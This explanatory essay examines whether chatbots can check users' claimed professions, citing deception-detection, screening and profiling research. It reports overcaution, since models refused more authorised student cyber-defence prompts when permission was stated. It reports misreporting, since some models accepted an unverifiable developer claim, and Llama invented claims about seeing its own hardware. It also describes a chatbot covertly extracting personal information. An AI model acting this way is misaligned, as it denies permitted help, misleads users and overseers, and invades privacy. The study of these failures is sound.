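Suppose the share of false claimants who mention their profession only after a refusal falls from 60% to 20%, while the share of honest locksmiths who do so stays at 40% because they haven't been studying how the model works. A late claim now has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the user has a 75% chance of being a locksmith. An early claim has a ratio of 60/80, which lowers the chance to 53%. A model that still penalised late claims would be penalising the more honest group. Even before the share of false claimants fell that far, the penalty would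 affect locksmiths who hadn't thought to mention their trade.

Users can hide a changed story in the same way. Someone who claims to be an insurance investigator in one chat can start the next by claiming to be a locksmith, and a model without access to the earlier chat can't detect the change. So a changed story is strong evidence of dishonesty when it appears, but its absence is only weak evidence of honesty. In the example, the chance that a user is a locksmith rises only from 60% to 64% if they don't switch professions.

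### Asking before refusing

A model could avoid much of this problem by asking about the user's job before refusing. A question like "What are you working on?" gives a locksmith an easy chance to mention his trade. Because the model asks everyone, the timing of the answer is no longer a cue, and honest people don't lose credibility for not mentioning their profession sooner.

The wording of the question matters because "Are you a locksmith?" names the condition, just as the refusal did, while an open question leaves a false claimant to guess it. Suppose 600 locksmiths and 400 other people would claim the trade after a refusal that names it, but 540 locksmiths and only 250 others would claim it in answer to an open question. The share of true claims would rise from 60% to 68%. Some of the 150 people who no longer make a false claim might give their real reason, because nobody has refused them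 yet. The film-goer could say she has just seen a heist film, and the forgetful owner could say the safe is his. The model could then give each of them a suitable answer.

A burglar can still guess the right answer, and the question delays a locksmith standing in a customer's house. The question is also awkward under OpenAI's October 2025 policy, which tells models not to ask questions to decide whether to refuse. A question that would improve the answer anyway, such as whether the customer wants to keep using the safe, is easier to justify.

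## Testing a claimed profession with questions

A model that asks a self-described locksmith about the job gives them a chance to explain themselves. It could also pose a *knowledge challenge*, a question that tests whether the user knows what someone in the profession would know. For example, it might ask what a relocker does and answer the user's request more fully if they get it right.

Questions can expose liars. The best evidence comes from airports, where trained security agents caught most of the people researchers had paid to lie to them.

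### The airport trial

Passengers who fly to the United States on an American airline go through a short security interview. Agents usually ask everyone the same questions and watch for signs such as sweating or agitation. *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) compared this method with one that tests whether the passenger's account is true.

Bower's *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* reports that researchers randomly chose 79 of 162 agents at seven major European airports for two weeks of training in the new method. The other 83 carried on as before. Over eight months, 204 mock passengers turned up with false stories about their backgrounds, which they'd each had a week to research. The University of Sussex's *Airport security study shows fraudsters more likely to be caught through conversation* says they received £60 for taking part and another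 £60 if they got through. The agents didn't know who the mock passengers were, and met only about one for every 1,000 genuine passengers.

Agents using the new method caught 66% of the mock passengers, and agents using the old one caught less than 5%. The trained agents also improved with practice, from 60% in the first month to 72% in the sixth, while the others fell to zero. (Accounts of the trial differ on whether 204 was the total number of mock passengers or roughly the number for each method.)

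The airport agents rarely suspected honest people. Bower reports that they flagged less than 1% of genuine passengers with either method, and some of those they flagged may have been lying too. By comparison, judges in the laboratory experiments described earlier disbelieved 39% of true statements.

If trained agents flagged 0.5% of genuine passengers, they were 132 times as likely to flag a mock passenger as a genuine one. But because mock passengers were rare, the agents would have flagged about 500 genuine passengers for every 66 mock ones. An airport can tolerate this because flagged passengers only face a closer check.

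False claims are much more common in the locksmith example, so the same accuracy would be very useful there. Among the 1,000 people who say they are locksmiths, a model would correctly flag 264 of the 400 false claimants and wrongly flag three of the 600 real locksmiths.

### How the interview works

The method is called Controlled Cognitive Engagement. Dando and Ormerod (2019), in *Noncoercive Human Intelligence Gathering*, describe three stages:

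1. The agent chats with the passenger to put them at ease and see how they normally talk.
2. The agent asks open questions that commit the passenger to a particular account.
3. The agent asks about something the passenger should know if that account is true.

The agent repeats the stages on other topics and decides after three rounds, which take about three minutes in total. If a passenger claims to have studied at Oxford, for instance, the agent might ask how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport. Someone who studied there can usually answer easily. An impostor realises that they should know the answer and that the agent knows this too.

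The method relies mainly on a change in the passenger's behaviour, so the agent doesn't need to know the bus routes. Liars tend to become evasive and give less information once the questions get specific. The questions also vary by passenger, so nobody can learn the answers in advance.

Other researchers were impressed but had reservations. In Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014), Levine called the results "jaw-dropping" if taken at face value. He thought airports should adopt the method and keep measuring its performance, but he doubted that the interviews were as easy for honest passengers as Ormerod and Dando believed. Mark Frank, a psychologist, pointed out to Bower that the mock passengers were in no danger of arrest, so they may have shown fewer signs of nervousness than real smugglers would. That would make the old method look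 worse than it is. Ormerod and Dando also have a commercial interest in the method, which they market through a company, according to their 2015 slides, also titled *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*.

For a chatbot, the larger problem is that the method depends on a live conversation. A passenger at a desk has to answer alone and within seconds while the agent listens for hesitation, whereas a chatbot user has time to look things up.

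### What makes an unexpected question work

Liars prepare answers to the questions they expect, and prepared lies contain fewer clues than spontaneous ones, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. An interviewer can get round this preparation by asking something unexpected, but a question that is equally hard for everyone does little to reveal who is lying. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* explains that a truth-teller should be able to recall the answer, while a liar has to invent it.

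"How long have you been a locksmith?" is a poor test because anyone posing as a locksmith will have a number ready. "What do you charge if you can't get the safe open?" is better. A working locksmith has probably had to settle that with customers, while someone who knows the trade only from films has probably never thought about it.

In *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024) tested unexpected questions on 60 Italian university students. Half answered truthfully about themselves. The other half had five minutes to memorise a false identity, including a date of birth and an address, and had to recite it correctly before the interview.

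The interviewer asked 36 questions in mixed order. Twelve were control questions that everyone had to answer truthfully, such as what month it was. Another 12 were about facts the students had written down or memorised, such as their month of birth. The other 12 required an extra step, such as giving the zodiac sign for that birthday.

| Type of question | Honest: average pause | Lying: average pause | Honest: errors out of 12 | Lying: errors out of 12 |
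|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Expected | 0.8 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected | 1.7 seconds | 5.9 seconds | 0.87 | 4.67 |

Liars did almost as well as honest students on the expected questions but much worse on the unexpected ones. A statistical model based on the students' pauses and errors classified 98% of them correctly. It mistook one honest student for a liar and missed no liars.

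That accuracy would probably be lower outside the laboratory. The liars had only just learned their false identities, and nobody paid them to succeed. Someone who had used a false identity for a year would know its zodiac sign. In a typed chat, a six-second pause could mean that the user was looking something up, typing slowly or talking to a customer.

The errors are more relevant to a chatbot. The interviewer could check the answers without outside records, because a person's zodiac sign follows from their stated birthday. But few facts about a job can be worked out from what a user has already said. Locksmiths, for example, differ in what they charge for a failed visit, so a model could tell that an answer was odd but seldom that it was wrong.

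Unexpected questions have also failed in a live test. In Parkhouse and Ormerod's *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (2018), 60 students collected boxes from a building on campus and 60 others pretended to have done so. Ten trained interviewers questioned them and then judged who was lying. They were right 54% of the time overall, which could have been due to chance. They did best with questions about space and time, such as where the boxes stood in relation to the door, but their 65% accuracy on these could also have been due to chance.

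People who read transcripts of the same interviews did better. With the questions about space and time, 111 readers correctly identified 67% of the truth-tellers and 70% of the liars. Truth-tellers were therefore about 2.2 times as likely as liars to be believed (a likelihood ratio of 67/30). This is encouraging for chatbots, which also judge from text, but the liars in the transcripts had to answer aloud and without help.

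Parkhouse and Ormerod also found that truth-tellers, like liars, had more difficulty with the unexpected questions than with the expected ones. They warn that interviewers who use such questions insensitively could mistake honest people for liars.

### Invented terms

A questioner can also ask about something that doesn't exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), the psychologist Delroy Paulhus and colleagues had people rate their familiarity with 150 names and terms, one in five of them invented. The scientific terms included real ones such as "photon" and "plate tectonics" alongside the invented "cholarine" and "plates of parallax". People show knowledge by recognising the real terms and rejecting the invented ones. Those who claim to know both kinds are exaggerating.

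A model could similarly ask a self-described locksmith whether they had worked with an invented type of relocker. This question has an advantage over most others because searching for the term wouldn't turn up a ready answer. However, an impostor could say no, as an honest locksmith would.

Real experts can also fail. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim familiarity with invented financial terms. A locksmith who has handled hundreds of parts may assume that an invented name is a regional term for a familiar part. The question also requires the model to mislead an honest user, who may reasonably resent it.

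### Screening questions for programmers

Researchers who study programmers often recruit them online and pay them well, so people who can't program have a reason to apply. For *Do you really code?* (2021), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues wrote 16 multiple-choice questions to screen out non-programmers. The questions had to be quick for a programmer to answer and hard for anyone else to guess or look up.

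They tried the questions on 50 programmers, both students and professionals, and on 100 people from groups with little or no programming experience. The table shows some of the results, with the likelihood ratio for a correct answer in the last column.

| Question | Programmers correct | Others correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which website do you use most for help with programming? | 100% | 6% | 17 |
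| What value does this short program return? | 94% | 7% | 13 |
| Which of these are valid hexadecimal numbers? | 70% | 6% | 12 |
| What is the parameter of this function? | 100% | 13% | 8 |
| What does a compiler do? | 100% | 33% | 3 |
| Which of these lesser-known languages have you worked with? | 98% | 91% | 1.1 |

The expected answer to the first question was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Every programmer got it right and hardly anyone else did, so a good question needn't be difficult. The last question used the invented-terms approach. All but one of the languages on the list were fake, and the right answer was "none of the above", which most non-programmers also chose because they had no reason to claim a language they had never heard of.

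Most of these ratios are far higher than any that the evidence on vocabulary supports. But the non-programmers weren't pretending, and they could choose "I don't know". Danilova and colleagues therefore recruited another 47 people who didn't claim any programming skill and asked them to pose as programmers. The team paid a €2 bonus for each correct answer to the eight most promising questions and allowed any method, including searching online. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) reports that the team eventually recommended six of the 16 questions.

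The researchers also tested 52 people whose profiles on Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, listed programming as a skill, and 42% of these people didn't meet the standard. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, only 33 of 129 self-described programmers could tell what a very simple program would print. These are among the few measurements of how often people claim a skill they seem to lack. The results don't show how many people lied, because someone who writes web pages or complicated spreadsheets may honestly consider that programming.

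Chatbots have since made these questions less useful. In *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers*, Serafini and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could easily solve Danilova and colleagues' questions. They wrote new questions based on pictures of programming concepts, and participants who tried to answer them with ChatGPT struggled. Current models are much better at reading images, so the new questions have probably lost much of their value too.

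Some researchers still use the original set of questions. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026), a survey of open-source software contributors, admitted only those who answered every screening question correctly, including those about the function's parameter and return value. Such a test can still keep out people who answer carelessly or don't bother to consult a chatbot. It is unlikely to stop someone who is already asking a chatbot how to open a safe, because they could get the answers from a second chatbot.

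### Models that wrote and marked their own test

A chatbot that quizzes a user has to choose the questions and judge the answers itself. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested an unusually powerful claimed role. They told each of five models that they had been part of the team that built it, and asked it to verify this from the conversation alone. The models were ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2.

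All five refused to accept the bare claim. Abbas and Xu then asked for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. They answered with public information about the models and detailed engineering explanations, then asked for a verdict of "Verified", "Not Verified" or "Cannot Verify".

| Model | Response to the request for a test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Declined to write one | Could not verify |
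| ChatGPT | Tested technical knowledge | Could not verify |
| Qwen | Wrote and marked a developer test | Verified |
| Mistral | Wrote and marked a developer test | Verified |
| Llama | Wrote and marked a developer test | Accepted the user as its developer |

Claude said it could ask about internal details but had nothing reliable to check the answers against. ChatGPT was willing to assess the user's knowledge but said this couldn't establish the user's identity.

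Qwen judged the answers too specific to be ordinary public knowledge. It welcomed the user back as a member of the original team and offered to help with the code. Mistral's questions covered, among other things, an undisclosed dataset and private evaluation methods. Mistral couldn't check the answers but judged them consistent with what a developer would know.

After accepting the user, Llama went further and claimed to see its own hidden settings and the computers it was running on. Some of its descriptions contradicted the actual set-up, a Windows machine the researchers had chosen.

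The accepted identity gave the user no extra access in these conversations. Qwen and Mistral wrote that a verified developer had no special access and faced the same safety rules as anyone else. These descriptions of their own behavior are weaker evidence than their responses to a series of restricted requests would have been. Llama did receive such requests and still refused to reveal server names, passwords for other services and similar secrets.

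Abbas and Xu are more concerned about what other software might do with a mistaken verdict. If an assistant saves a conversation summary that includes "role: developer, status: verified", another program, or the same assistant a week later, might treat that as established and grant access. Abbas and Xu recommend that only a system outside the model should be able to create or change a record of who the user is.

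The study covers only five models and reports no repeated runs, so another attempt with the same model might have ended differently. Each model wrote its own questions, which makes it hard to compare how strict the models were. The study included no genuine developers, so it can't show how much better they would have done. It does show that a model can recognise that it can't verify a claim and then, a few messages later, declare the claim verified.

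### What a correct answer leaves open

A correct answer shows, at most, that the user knows something about the subject. Many people who aren't locksmiths know about locks, and Collins could discuss gravitational waves well enough to pass as a physicist without being one.

In a chat, a correct answer may not even show that the user knows the subject, because they can copy it from a manual or another chatbot. The model could ask about something unpublished, such as the internal customs of a particular firm, but it probably couldn't check the answer. So a false claimant can look up the answers to most of the questions that the model can check reliably.

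Some services used to check identity by asking people about a former address or the size of a loan, on the theory that nobody else would know. But thieves could often find or buy the answers. In its current Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (2025), the US standards agency NIST rules out such questions as a way to verify identity. The rule covers identity, not occupation, but questions that test a claimed occupation have much the same weakness. A chatbot that quizzes a locksmith also usually has no record to check the answers against, while a company asking about a loan had a credit file.

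Experts who interview people face to face can also accept an impostor. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains employees to recognise scams, announced that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. The company discovered the deception after his new work computer began loading malware. In another case, American prosecutors described a scheme that had placed remote workers linked to North Korea at more than 300 companies.

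Many of these workers can program well enough to keep the jobs. Their claim to be software engineers is true, so a harder programming test wouldn't expose their lies about who they are and whom they work for.

### The value of a quiz in numbers

Suppose a model quizzes all 1,000 people who say they are locksmiths, and 90% of the 600 real locksmiths and 80% of the 400 false claimants answer correctly. These pass rates are invented. Most of the false claimants looked up the answer, and some locksmiths made a mistake or misunderstood the question.

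A pass has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or about 1.1, and raises the probability that the user is a locksmith from 60% to 63%. A fail has a ratio of 10/20, or 0.5, and lowers the probability to 43%. Failing is more informative than passing, but 60 of the 140 people who fail are real locksmiths.

The quiz is even weaker evidence of the user's purpose. If, as before, 98% of the locksmiths and 80% of the false claimants have a harmless purpose, then so do 91% of those who pass and 88% of those who fail. By the threshold set out earlier, the result could change the model's decision only if the possible harm was between about 7 and 10.5 times the benefit. In every other case, the quiz would take up time without changing the model's answer.

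Harder questions wouldn't necessarily help. They might stop more film-goers but would also stop apprentices, and a chatbot can answer many questions that an experienced locksmith can't. If the quiz were so hard that only 70% of locksmiths passed while 80% of false claimants still did, passing would be slight evidence *against* the claim.

### What questioning costs honest users

Being questioned needn't be unpleasant. Dando and Ormerod (2020), in *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening*, surveyed 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow, half of whom had gone through the new interview. Those passengers spoke about 203 words on average, compared with 26 in the standard interview, but rated their enjoyment at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1. They were about as willing to share personal information as those given the standard interview, though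 one objected to being asked about their history.

Such questions would probably be less welcome from a chatbot. Air passengers expect security checks, and the new interview took no longer than the old one and felt like a friendly conversation. A locksmith who asks a chatbot about a safe expects an answer, so a quiz would feel like an accusation. Programmers have complained about tests even when paid. Danilova and colleagues describe a study that replaced a short programming task with five multiple-choice questions because participants thought the task took too long.

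Some honest users would also fail. In the programmer study, 30% of real programmers got the hexadecimal question wrong, although some of their colleagues find it elementary. Requiring several correct answers would make more honest users fail. If a locksmith has a 90% chance of getting each question right, and the questions are unrelated, the chance of getting five in a row right is 59%.

### Questions that help without verifying anything

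A question can be worth asking even if the answer gives no evidence about the user's honesty. If the answer would be useful even when the user was certainly telling the truth, the question is part of the help; otherwise, it only tests the user.

For the safe, the model might ask whether the dial turns freely, or whether the customer has what the manufacturer needs to recover the combination. Someone posing as a locksmith can lie in reply, but an honest locksmith gets better advice and has no reason to feel accused. If an answer contradicts something the user said earlier, the model can take that into account.

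Sometimes the user's knowledge matters more than their job. Suppose a self-described nurse asks what volume of a drug to draw up, and the model asks for the concentration on the vial, which it needs for the calculation. If the user doesn't understand the question, they may be a new nurse, a tired one or not a nurse at all, but in each case giving them a volume without explanation would be dangerous. The model should explain more, or tell them to check with a pharmacist, without first deciding whether they lied.

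## What language models infer about a user from text

A language model can infer facts about people without asking them questions. For example, someone who mentions a van, an early start and a customer's jammed lock suggests that they work as a locksmith, even if they don't say so. Researchers study such inferences either by asking a model to guess facts about a writer or by testing whether the numbers inside the model as it reads correlate with something about the writer, such as expertise.

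If either method worked well enough, a model could compare the profession a user claims with the one that their writing suggests.

### Asking a model to guess

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user, including age, location, education and occupation. GPT-4 inferred that one writer was in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. The most accurate model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time.

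Staab and colleagues labeled the profiles by reading them, so a guess counted as correct if it matched the judgment of a careful human reader, who could also be wrong. Only 79 of the 1,184 labels were occupations, and the readers put 72 of those in the two easiest of five difficulty grades. The overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out someone's job from faint hints.

Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, compared three methods for inferring users' attributes from their posts, using invented users whose attributes were known. The simplest method gives GPT-4o all of a user's posts at once. GraphProfiler has the model build a network of the jobs, places and other details in the posts, then answers from the network and cites the posts it relied on. The simple method got 88.7% of the attributes right, and GraphProfiler 86.7%. GraphProfiler was the most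 accurate on education, at 85% or more. On occupation, at least one of the methods reached about 93%, and Khan and colleagues describe GraphProfiler as competitive.

The marking was lenient. For education, only the level counted, so a nursing degree and a law degree were treated as the same answer. For occupation, a close synonym or a compatible type of role counted as correct. That is enough for choosing how to explain something, but a model checking a credential claim would need to tell a locksmith from an alarm installer. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), most occupation mistakes were between neighbouring categories like these.

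Models are also less accurate at inferring occupations that were absent from their training examples. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could recover a user's occupation from a set of dialogues, and accuracy fell to 65% on 32 such occupations.

### Profiles of real chatbot users

In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki (2026) recruited 15 people in Japan who had paid for ChatGPT for more than six months. They asked it to profile them from their real conversations and then rated the results. With GPT-5.2 Thinking, 72% of the inferences scored 5 or 6 out of 6 for accuracy. The model inferred an occupation for 13 of the 15 people, but for 12 people it also listed an occupation among the facts they had told it, so in most cases it may have only repeated what they had said.

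In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) paid three annotators to check 1,983 attributes that a model had inferred about 77 users, 47 of them real and the rest synthetic. The annotators found problems with 22% more of the attributes from real conversations than from synthetic ones. They agreed with one another only modestly, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

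The most common fault in the attributes the annotators doubted was generalising from too little evidence, which accounted for 54% of them. For example, the model inferred from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16%, the model treated details of the task as facts about the user. For example, it attributed five years of marketing experience to a user who had asked for a fictional cover letter.

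These errors matter for credential claims. If a novelist asks for a locksmith's cover letter, the model could record her as a locksmith. If she later claims to be one, that record would seem to support her, although it came from her fiction. But many such errors look fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to flag doubtful attributes and had the original model revise them. In a test on 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

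### The expertise vector

A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to how expert the user seems.

They wrote two sets of sentences that name no profession. One set sounds expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years." The other sounds like a beginner, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They averaged the model's numbers over each set and took the difference:

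**e** = average for expert sentences − average for novice sentences

The result, **e**, is the *expertise vector*. To score a new message, they took the model's numbers at the last token, **h**, and measured how far these extend in the direction of **e**:

*E* = (**h** · **e**) / ‖**e**‖

Here ‖**e**‖ is the length of **e**. A real list has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the expert average is (5, 6) and the novice average is (2, 2), then **e** is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A message with the numbers (4, 3) scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/5, or 4.8. A message with (1, 2) scores (1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5, or 2.2, so the first message is rated more expert.

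A direction found this way might not affect how the model treats a user. To test this, Fuentes and Mueller added a multiple of **e** to the model's activations while it was answering, a technique called *steering*, and measured the reading level of the replies. Adding **e** made the replies harder to read and subtracting it made them easier. This would be expected if the model were adjusting to the user's expertise, but a direction that tracked formality could have had the same effect.

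The results of a second test are harder to explain by formality. The models read 111 CVs for an IT job and decided whether to hire each candidate. Gemma-2-2B hired 50% without steering, 75% when steered towards expertise and 25% when steered away from it. The other two models also hired fewer candidates when steered away from expertise. But in Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the expertise vector doesn't reliably measure perceived competence in every model.

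### Does the stated profession fit the question?

Fuentes and Mueller then used the score to compare professions that matched a question with professions that didn't. GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each of 20 occupations, ranging from what an apprentice might ask to what someone with 20 years' experience might. A sentence of the form "For reference, I am a [profession]" followed each question. The profession either matched the question or was one of three picked at random from unrelated fields. For instance, a question about reversing a linked list might come from a developer or a carpenter.

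For nearly every occupation, the average score was higher when the claimed profession matched the question. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of fit inside a model. It suggests that the model's internal state depends on both the claim and how well it suits the question.

The experiment can't show whether the model recognises an honest claim, because it involved no people making true or false claims. A burglar who asks about a safe will say he is a locksmith, so his message should get the same boost in score as a locksmith's. The results are also averages, so they don't show how often the score would misjudge an individual message. Part of the difference may only reflect that "developer" and "linked list" often appear together in text.

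Fuentes and Mueller tested three small open models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. Much larger commercial models may represent expertise differently.

### Demographic details that shift the score

Fuentes and Mueller also added descriptions such as "I'm a woman" while keeping the question the same. Some of the effects were reasonable. Adults scored higher than children, and in two of the three models college graduates scored higher than people who hadn't been to college. (Even that could mislead a model about locksmiths, who mostly learn their trade outside universities.)

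But the scores also shifted with details irrelevant to competence. Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Because the bias differs between models, a developer could not remove it with the same correction in each. The paper's main text reports effects of race and gender, but a figure caption reports no significant differences, so it is unclear how firm these results are.

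The evidence on income is clearer because differences by income also appeared in the replies. Users who described themselves as high-income generally got more complex answers than those who described themselves as low-income. Stating a relevant profession reduced many of the gaps, though in Gemma-2-9B it often increased the variation in scores.

A model may pick up such details even when users don't state them. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) found in *Hidden Signals in Language* that even simple classifiers could detect signs of a writer's gender, age and country in Reddit comments. If a model used an expertise score to judge credential claims, two locksmiths who asked the same question could be treated differently because of how they write. Someone who checked only the replies might miss this. In the hiring test, the rates were about the same for every group, although steering the underlying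 scores could still influence decisions.

### Language models as lie detectors

None of this shows that a model can tell when someone has made up a profession. Researchers have tested models as lie detectors, but on hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and denials of cheating.

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found that people judged 59–64% of statements true, depending on the instructions, while early models judged 67–99% true. Later models vary more. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, with three different instructions. On average, models trained to reason step by step called 59% of the reviews true, compared with 71% for other models.

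Some models instead tend to judge statements false. In one of the 12 studies mentioned earlier, from Markowitz and Levine's *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), the AI judges caught most lies but also judged most true statements to be lies. Higley's *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (2025) reports that the same model tended to judge statements true when people talked about their friends.

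In the largest of these experiments, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 judgments of 700 statements from four models. They gave the models instructions based on seven theories of deception and, in half of the runs, passages from the research behind the theory. The passages did not affect accuracy. The instructions changed it only slightly, from 51% to 59%, but greatly changed how often the models judged statements to be honest.

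The table gives accuracy on truths and lies separately. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of being believed, as was done for the human judges earlier.

| Model and instructions | Truths correct | Lies correct | Ratio if believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, neutral | 92% | 33% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, told that half are lies | 61% | 50% | 1.2 |
| o3, neutral | 75% | 59% | 1.8 |
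| o3, told that the text might be deceptive | 74% | 75% | 3.0 |
| o3, told that half are lies | 74% | 60% | 1.9 |
| Four models, without research passages | 62% | 44% | 1.1 |
| Four models, truth-default theory | 89% | 13% | 1.0 |
| Four models, told to look for checkable details | 39% | 78% | 1.8 |

The first five rows come from Barkett and colleagues, and the last three come from Markowitz and Levine (2026). The last two rows combine runs with and without the research passages.

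Telling Haiku that half the reviews were fake made it less trusting, but no better at distinguishing truths from lies. It caught more lies but wrongly rejected more truths, and its ratio fell slightly. The same instruction barely affected o3, which already called a little over half the reviews true. So a stated base rate can change how readily a model believes people without improving its judgment, though these tests stated only one rate, 50%.

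If the last two rows applied to the 1,000 people who say they are locksmiths, 600 of them truthfully, a model following truth-default theory would believe 532 locksmiths and 349 false claimants. About 60% of those it believed would be genuine, the same share as in the whole group. A model looking for checkable details would believe only 236 locksmiths and 87 false claimants. Of these, 73% would be genuine, but the model would disbelieve 364 real locksmiths.

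The ratio of 3 for o3 is the most encouraging result, but it comes from fake hotel reviews, which seem unusually easy to detect. When Markowitz and Levine told models to look for details and complications, without the research passages, the models correctly classified about 70% of both truthful and fake hotel reviews. With the same instructions, the models recognised 42% of sincere opinions about friends and 61% of insincere ones, which is close to guessing. Researchers have used the hotel reviews since 2011, so some models may have seen them in training, with the answers.

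The cues that models use to detect deception transfer badly to credential claims. According to *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), models may judge whether a statement is factually plausible instead of whether its author is sincere. "I'm a locksmith" is plausible whether or not it is true. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found that models gave too much weight to specific detail. They classed 67 hotel reviews that lacked it as deceptive, 13 of them wrongly. A model that relied on this cue would also class a bare credential claim as deceptive, even if it were true, as would the detail rule described earlier.

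### Guessing a job and detecting a lie about it

High accuracy at guessing occupations can make lie detection look easier than it is, because the people in the attribute studies, like those in the medical search logs, weren't pretending to belong to another profession.

Suppose a model labels 85% of locksmiths as locksmiths from their writing, but only 5% of honest users with other jobs. If people posing as locksmiths also got the label 5% of the time, it would have a likelihood ratio of 17 and would raise the probability that a self-described locksmith is genuine from 60% to 96%. But if they get the label 70% of the time because they write about locks and customers, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only to 65%, even though the model guesses honest users' jobs just as accurately.

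Researchers would need messages from real practitioners and from people with a reason to impersonate them, all asking for the same thing, to measure the second ratio. Abbas and Xu's test of a model's judgment comes closest, but it used only false claims, so a ratio can't be calculated from it.

As with claims to a profession, text written before the user had any motive to lie is better evidence. A year of questions about running a dental practice would count against a later claim to be a locksmith, but it wouldn't be conclusive. Agarwalla and Sayer point out that several people may share an account and that people misrepresent themselves online. The user may also have been asking for a novel about a dentist.

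### The privacy objection

The model would have to search a year of conversations about other things to find that contradiction. The user described a dental practice to get help with it, not to have their honesty judged later. A developer who wanted to catch users who lie about their profession this way would also have to profile honest users, who are probably the majority.

Staab and colleagues argue that inferring such facts can violate privacy even when each piece of text seems harmless. The European Union's data protection law defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which they read as covering every attribute they tested, including occupation.

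Searching a user's text for clues about their job can also reveal more sensitive facts. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right for 80% of the demographic and socioeconomic attributes it inferred, and for 75% of those about mental health.

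Users can't easily prevent these inferences by being careful about what they write. Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer many attributes after software had removed identifying details. Khan and colleagues deleted the posts that GraphProfiler had cited for its correct guesses about invented users, and it still got 66% of those guesses right from the remaining posts. They warn that the same method could be used for surveillance.

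Covert questioning raises a similar problem. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with a public task, such as friendly conversation, and a hidden task of steering the user into revealing personal information. A model that chats with a locksmith about his day while secretly scoring his answers would do much the same, even if its developer meant well.

One argument for letting a model draw inferences about users is that it can't avoid doing so. If a user writes "I'm a locksmith" and the model skips the basics, it has made an inference the user wanted. This is a good reason to use the current message, and perhaps earlier messages on the same subject, but a much weaker reason to search unrelated conversations or infer someone's income or health to decide whether they are honest.

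By the thresholds set out earlier, profiling could help only with requests of moderate risk, and the evidence that it would expose people who lie about their profession is weak. This weakens another defense of profiling, that preventing serious harm can justify some intrusion. An outside check may require more personal information, such as a photo ID, but users know what they are handing over and can decide not to apply.

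If a developer lets a model use old conversations to judge a claim, the model should tell the user what it has inferred and let them correct it. A novelist could then explain that a cover letter in an old conversation was for a character.

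## How language models respond to claimed professions

A model could infer a lot about its users and still give them all the same answer. In several studies from 2026, models refused more often when a prompt mentioned a professional role or permission to do the work. Saying "I'm a locksmith" ought to have the opposite effect on a question about a safe, since it gives a good reason for asking.

### Student defenders who mentioned permission

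*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students had permission for this work, but the three models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that contained a sign of authorisation, such as the words "blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of the others.

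Words such as "exploit" and "payload" also made refusals more likely. Among prompts with such words, the models refused 50.0% of those that showed a sign of authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't. The published percentages imply that the 50.0% figure covers only about ten prompts, so it could easily be far off. Only about 140 of the 2,390 prompts contained a sign of authorisation.

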